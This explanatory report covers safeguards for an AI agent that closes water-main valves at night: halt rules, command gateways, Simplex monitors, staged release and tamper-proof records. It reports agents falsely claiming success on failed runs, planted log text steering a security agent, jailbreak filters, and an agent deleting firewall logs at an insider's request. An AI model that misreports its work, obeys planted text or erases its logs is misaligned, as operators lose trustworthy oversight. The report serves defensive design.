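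An automatic halt shouldn't rely on the agent's account of its own work. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined thousands of test runs and found that in some customer-service tasks, agents claimed success in 45 to 48 percent of the runs they had failed. In another customer-service setting, the share was only 3 percent. Language models that reviewed the runs were poor at detecting these false claims, partly because they relied on the agent's confident closing words. The utility would do better to measure the flow after the agent reports closing a valve.

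Separate software can also watch for signs that a run is going wrong, such as unusual tool calls or delays. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (2026) tested such detectors on 2,823 runs. The longer a run continued after going wrong, the greater the more elaborate detector's advantage over one that was 50 times cheaper. The water agent's runs last only minutes, so a few fixed halt rules are probably a better choice than an elaborate detector.

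Stopping a signal-triggered agent requires ending the current run, disabling the trigger so that the next alarm doesn't start another, cancelling the agent's credentials and clearing any commands still waiting. A switch that sends the agent a request to stop depends on the agent to comply.

Once the agent has stopped, the equipment needs a safe state, which for a water supply is rarely "off". Running the pumps at a fixed night-time speed does limited harm whether a main has burst or a pump has failed, while the old controller would speed up the pumps in both cases. A safe state for the valves is harder to choose, because reopening a valve is right if the agent closed it by mistake but wrong if the main has burst. The utility could leave every valve where it is and call the engineer.

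### A security agent with a fixed vocabulary

*Constrained-Action AI Remediation for SIEM/XDR via a NeMo-Guardrails Proxy* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) tested a closed list of actions on an agent that responds to computer security alerts. The agent can ask to block an internet address, stop a program, quarantine or delete a file, disable a user account, or run a script prepared from a template. It supplies only an action and an argument, such as an address, and the management software fills in a ready-made command.

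Before sending the command, that software checks that the action is on the list, that the argument has the right format, and that the finished command uses only approved programs and contains no dangerous characters. It also limits how many actions it takes per cycle and waits before repeating an action for the same rule and target. An attacker who plants text in a log can still influence which action the agent chooses and what it targets, but can't make it compose a new command.

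In a live test, three simulated attacks produced 54 alerts, and the agent proposed 41 actions:

| Simulated attack | Proposed actions | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Password guessing | 36 address blocks | Correct action and target |
| Remote control of a computer | 1 request to stop a program | Correct action, but with a target taken from the wrong field |
| Misuse of a valid account | 4 address blocks | The agent never asked to disable the account |

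All 41 actions required manual approval, and the system carried out none of them. Koutidis and colleagues report that the argument check would have rejected the wrong target and that the closed list kept the other four errors within a safe set. The second claim overstates how safe the list is, because blocking an address can cut off a company's own staff if an attacker gets their address into the log. The argument check would pass that address because it looks like any other. It would also pass "valve 22" when that is the wrong valve, so a closed list still needs preconditions.

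The design also puts a filter in front of the model to detect hostile instructions. The filter raised detection from 25.0 to 94.5 percent of 200 hostile texts and wrongly blocked only one of 1,000 ordinary log lines. The hostile texts were standard jailbreak prompts, some of them disguised, so the result is little evidence of how well the filter would detect false diagnoses like those of Pasquini and colleagues, which contain no suspicious request. The filter also raised the median time per call from 0.31 to 14.14 seconds. Putting a smaller model in front of the filter cut the median to 0.18 seconds but lowered detection to 58.0 percent.

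In the live test, 19 to 58 seconds passed between an alert and a proposed action, which would be fast enough for a burst main. Koutidis and colleagues suggest the design would suit industrial equipment because it limits what a wrong decision can do, but they haven't tested it on such equipment.

### The Simplex architecture

A gateway checks one command at a time, whereas the *Simplex architecture* monitors the state of the equipment. Engineers developed it to test new controllers on safety-critical systems. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025) describes its three parts: a complex controller that does the work well but has no safety guarantee, a simple safe controller that can halt the system or keep it stable, and a monitor that switches control between them.

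*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of a system that keeps aircraft from hitting the ground. Its safe controller only rolls the aircraft to a set position and pulls up.

The monitor has to switch to the safe controller early enough for it to keep the system safe. In one method, described in *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the monitor checks whether the system would stay safe if the complex controller ran for one more interval and the safe controller then took over. If so, the complex controller may continue.

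Suppose the water agent manages the pumps that fill a storage tank, and the level must never drop below 2.00 metres. The level can fall by at most 2 centimetres a minute, the monitor checks it every minute, and the backup pump needs 10 minutes to stop the fall (illustrative numbers). The monitor must switch no later than at

minimum level + fastest fall × (check interval + backup time) = 2.00 + 0.02 × (1 + 10) = 2.22 metres.

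This protects the tank however badly the agent behaves, as long as the assumptions hold. If a burst drains the tank at 5 centimetres a minute, switching at 2.22 metres could be too late to stop the level falling to 1.67 metres. The level gauge also has to be accurate. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* also points out that the guarantee depends on the monitor and the safe controller running correctly, so they shouldn't share a computer with the agent.

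Proving in advance that a backup controller is safe can be difficult. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, replaced this proof with checks while the system runs. In one case study, neural networks steered groups of F-16 aircraft without collisions, although the networks sometimes issued unsafe commands. A cautious monitor takes control away from the complex controller unnecessarily. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) mentions variants in which the safe controller passes some information to the complex one to reduce these interventions.

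*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) cautions that Simplex isn't straightforward to apply to language-model agents, because their failures come from faulty reasoning rather than broken hardware or a clear programming error. The main difficulty for the utility is that Simplex needs a boundary that sensors can measure, such as a limit on the tank level, and a wrong diagnosis has no such boundary. Simplex can keep the tank from emptying after the agent closes the wrong valve, but it can't determine which valve the agent should close.

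A related option is to let the model adjust only the settings of a proven controller. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, rates this as the best compromise between capability and guarantees. For the water agent, the setting would be the target pressure.

### How agents handle events that arrive during a task

*Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in a simulated smartphone where messages and other events arrive while the agent works. Time passes while the model thinks. GPT-5 at its highest reasoning setting had the best overall score, 42 percent, but scored 0 percent on tasks with deadlines. When the clock stopped while it thought, it scored 34 percent on the same tasks, so slowness caused many of the failures. The tested models date from 2025, and newer ones may do much better.

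*Async-RBench* (October 2026) compared two ways of delivering results from helper agents. All nine agents did worse when results arrived while they were working, completing 26.0 percent of tasks on average, compared with 29.7 percent when results came in batches. Some agents finished before using results they needed or acted on assumptions without checking the evidence.

Waiting is difficult for agents too. *SentinelBench* (Maldaner, Fourney and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 100 monitoring tasks, such as reporting when a share price reached a certain value. In 20 of them, the event never happened. GPT-5.4 either chose how long to sleep between checks or used a tool that watched the page and called the model only when something changed.

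| GPT-5.4 | Own sleep times | Watching tool |
|---|---|---|
| All tasks, up to 10 minutes | 68% | 75% |
| Tasks in which the event never happened | 70% | 95% |
| All tasks, stretched to up to 40 minutes | 56% | 69% |
| Median cost per stretched task | $4.65 | $0.48 |

When the agent chose its own sleep times, it sometimes stopped monitoring early even though it had recognised that the event hadn't happened. This is a good reason for the utility to leave the waiting to a separate trigger.

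The tasks in *Gaia2* and *SentinelBench* begin with a user's request. *AutoBuddy* (Chen, Madrigal Diaz and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to signal-triggered work because its agents search a simulated employee's emails, chats and files for work that needs doing, then do it. Across 120 tasks, 17 models scored between 0.23 and 0.70 out of 1. Claude Haiku 4.5 never found half of the tasks. The strongest models failed mostly while carrying tasks out, especially in business systems such as finance and customer records. How accurately a model identified tasks was only weakly related to how well it completed them. The utility should therefore test separately whether the agent recognises a burst and whether it handles one correctly.

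### Testing and release

Replaying old alarms is an easy way to begin testing, but the recorded data doesn't change when the agent acts. If the agent closes a valve in the test, the recorded pressure continues as though the valve were open. Replay therefore tests the agent's decisions only up to its first action, and testing what happens after that requires a simulator.

The utility should also inject faults. It can freeze a gauge, deliver an alarm twice or four hours late, lose the valve's confirmation, or cut the connection to the model during a run. The gateway needs its own test, in which a simple program takes the model's place and sends the worst commands it can. This shows what the controls stop on their own.

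Suppose the agent then handles 300 test alarms without a harmful command. If its true failure rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of this clean result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5 percent when

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099.

The test therefore rules out failure rates above about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence. For *n* trials without a failure, this upper limit is approximately 3/*n*. One failure in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6 percent.

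At 200 runs a day, a 1 percent limit on the failure rate still allows two failures a day. To show that the agent fails less than once a year at that pace, the utility would need about 219,000 trials without a failure. The trials must also be independent and resemble the alarms the agent will face. If the utility replays 30 old alarms ten times each, and the agent always responds to a given alarm in the same way, it has only 30 independent trials, and the upper limit is about 9.5 percent. The calculation also doesn't cover an attacker, who can look for an alarm that makes the agent fail.

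Next, the agent can run on live signals without permission to act, while the utility compares its proposals with what the engineers do. This is safe but slow, because at about one real fault a week, collecting 300 takes almost six years. The utility can show fairly quickly that the agent handles false alarms well, but for real bursts it has to rely on simulation and strict limits.

The agent's authority can then grow in steps:

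| Stage | What the agent may do | Illustrative condition for the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | Log its proposals | 300 varied alarms without a harmful proposal |
| Notify | Send messages to the engineer | Three months with few unnecessary calls |
| Ask | Prepare actions for approval | 50 requests, including test requests, with no serious error |
| Act | Take a few actions within limits | – |

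*Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* proposes an "operational assurance contract" that specifies the permitted tools, required evidence, checks, budgets, reversal duties and records for each step. Its value in practice is still unproven. Agents also have to be able to move back down the stages. A wrong valve closure should move the agent down one stage, and a new model should start again at the silent stage, because the old test results don't apply to it.

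### The six agencies' advice

On 1 May 2026, six security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom published joint guidance, as CISA (2026) announced. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) recommends AI agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and advises organisations to consider simpler solutions first. It is more specific than the agencies' December 2025 principles for industrial plants about what an agent should be unable to do:

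- It should stop and refer the matter to a person when the situation is uncertain.
- It shouldn't decide which of its actions need approval. Designers or operators should decide that.
- It shouldn't be able to change its own permissions or write to its own logs.
- It should begin with little access and gain more in phases, with a way to return to an earlier version.
- It should have limits on its use of resources that interrupt long-running tasks.

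The guidance also recommends System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a method for finding dangerous interactions between parts that each work correctly. For every command, engineers ask how it could cause harm if it came when it shouldn't, failed to come when it should, came at the wrong time, or lasted too long. For a command to close a valve, the last question identifies the risk that the valve is closed correctly but nobody reopens it after the repair, which tests of the initial decision would miss.

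The guidance advises organisations to plan for unexpected behaviour by "prioritising resilience, reversibility and risk containment over efficiency gains". A July notice from the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), prompted by the break-in at Hugging Face, repeated that autonomy should increase only as confidence and safeguards mature.

This advice is sensible but leaves gaps for an agent that runs at night. "Stop and ask a person" is a safe default only if the person answers in time. The guidance suggests having several agents approve moderately risky actions, but agents built on similar models may make the same mistake. The guidance also sets no acceptable failure rate or response time. On a strict reading, it would keep the water agent from closing any valve without approval, because cutting off a street's water is not a low-risk task.

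### What the record must hold

When an engineer asks an agent to close a valve, her request explains much of what follows. For an action nobody asked for, the record has to supply that explanation. It should include:

- the signal, with its source, its identifier, and the times of measurement and arrival;
- the trigger's version and the values that made it fire;
- everything the model received, with the source of each part, and the versions of the model and its instructions;
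- each tool call and its result;
- each check the gateway made, and any approval, with the name of the approver and how often the agent used it;
- the command, the equipment's confirmation, and the readings before and after;
- who received a message, and when.

Existing records often lack some of these. Shah and Kathrotia cite a study that replayed agents' logs through a monitor and found that the logs rarely included approvals and never included times. The record should also cover alarms that didn't start a run. Otherwise, nobody can investigate why the agent did nothing during a real burst.

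The software around the agent should write the record, since the model may misreport what it read or why it acted. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an update agent with such broad permissions that it deletes firewall logs when a malicious insider asks it to. Keeping the record where the agent can't write to it prevents such deletions. Shah and Kathrotia also recommend a *hash chain*, in which each entry contains a short code computed from the previous entry. This makes later changes visible, but it can't reveal an event that the software never recorded.

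### A specification for the water agent

This specification describes the agent at the final stage of release. All numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Specification |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Limit damage from a burst main in the north district until an engineer takes over |
| Signals | Pressure from gauges 14, 15 and 16, and flow from a meter on a separate network, every 30 seconds. Readings expire after 2 minutes. The agent doesn't read emails or residents' leak reports. |
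| Trigger | Pressure below 3.0 bar for 3 minutes at any gauge. That gauge can't start another run until it has read 3.3 bar. After 20 runs in a day, alarms go straight to the engineer. |
| Identity | A new credential for each run, tied to the alarm and valid for 15 minutes. Only the gateway can operate equipment. |
| Actions without approval | Read sensors and the maintenance list, up to 60 times a run. Send 3 messages a run. Change the target pressure by up to 0.1 bar, between 3.8 and 4.4 bar, once a run and 6 times a day. Close one of side-street valves 21 to 24, once a run and twice a day. |
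| Preconditions | For a pressure change, two gauges below 3.0 bar. For a valve, also flow at least 30% above normal, no fire call or hydrant work in the district, and a calculated hospital pressure above 2.5 bar after closure. |
| Approvals | The duty engineer must approve any other valve closure and any reopening. The gateway calls her deputy after 5 minutes, and the request lapses after 10. |
| Urgent calls | The gateway calls the engineer at once if two gauges are low, flow is abnormal, a valve closes, a budget runs out or the agent halts. Other messages wait until 7 a.m. |
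| Halt conditions | Two rejected commands in a run, a closure that doesn't reduce flow within 5 minutes, hospital pressure below 2.5 bar, loss of the record store, or use of the stop switch in the control room |
| Safe state | Trigger off, credentials cancelled, waiting commands cleared. Pumps run at a fixed 70% of full speed, and valves stay where they are. Only the owner can restart the agent. |
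| Records | Every item in the list above, in a store the agent can't write to, for two years |
| Named owner | The head of network control, by name, with a named deputy. The owner reviews every valve command and rejection the next working day and approves every change to the model, instructions or limits. |

The most debatable entry lets the agent close a side-street valve without approval. A utility that strictly follows the six agencies' guidance would move this entry to the approvals row and accept the extra water loss while waiting for the engineer to wake up and approve the closure.

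Now suppose gauge 14 develops a fault at 3 a.m. and reads 2.9 bar, although the real pressure is 4.2.

| Time | What happens |
|---|---|
| 3:00 | Gauge 14 drops to 2.9 bar. Gauges 15 and 16 stay at 4.2. |
| 3:03 | The trigger fires, and the gateway issues a credential for one run. |
| 3:04 | The agent reads the other gauges, the flow meter and the maintenance list. Everything else looks normal. |
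| 3:05 | The model wrongly concludes that a small main has burst near gauge 14 and asks to close valve 22. |
| 3:05 | The gateway reads the gauges itself and rejects the request, because only one is below 3.0 bar. |
| 3:06 | The agent receives the reason, reports a probable gauge fault and ends the run. |
| 7:00 | The engineer receives the report and sends a technician. |

The false alarm results in one short run and a visit from a technician. Gauge 14 still reads 2.9 bar, but it can't trigger another run until its reading has recovered to 3.3 bar. If the model had tried again to close the valve, the second rejection would have halted the agent and woken the engineer.

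A fault in the gauges' shared network could have made all three read low, but a normal reading on the separate flow meter would still have blocked the closure. An attacker who opens a hydrant could pass the pressure and flow checks, and the gateway might then let the agent close one side-street valve. It would also call the engineer immediately, so the likely harm is one street without water until she reopens the valve.

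The next day, the owner finds the rejected request in the record and adds the alarm to the replay tests. The utility counts the request as a model failure even though no valve moved. If it counted only wrong closures, the model could get steadily worse without anyone noticing until the gateway let a bad request through.
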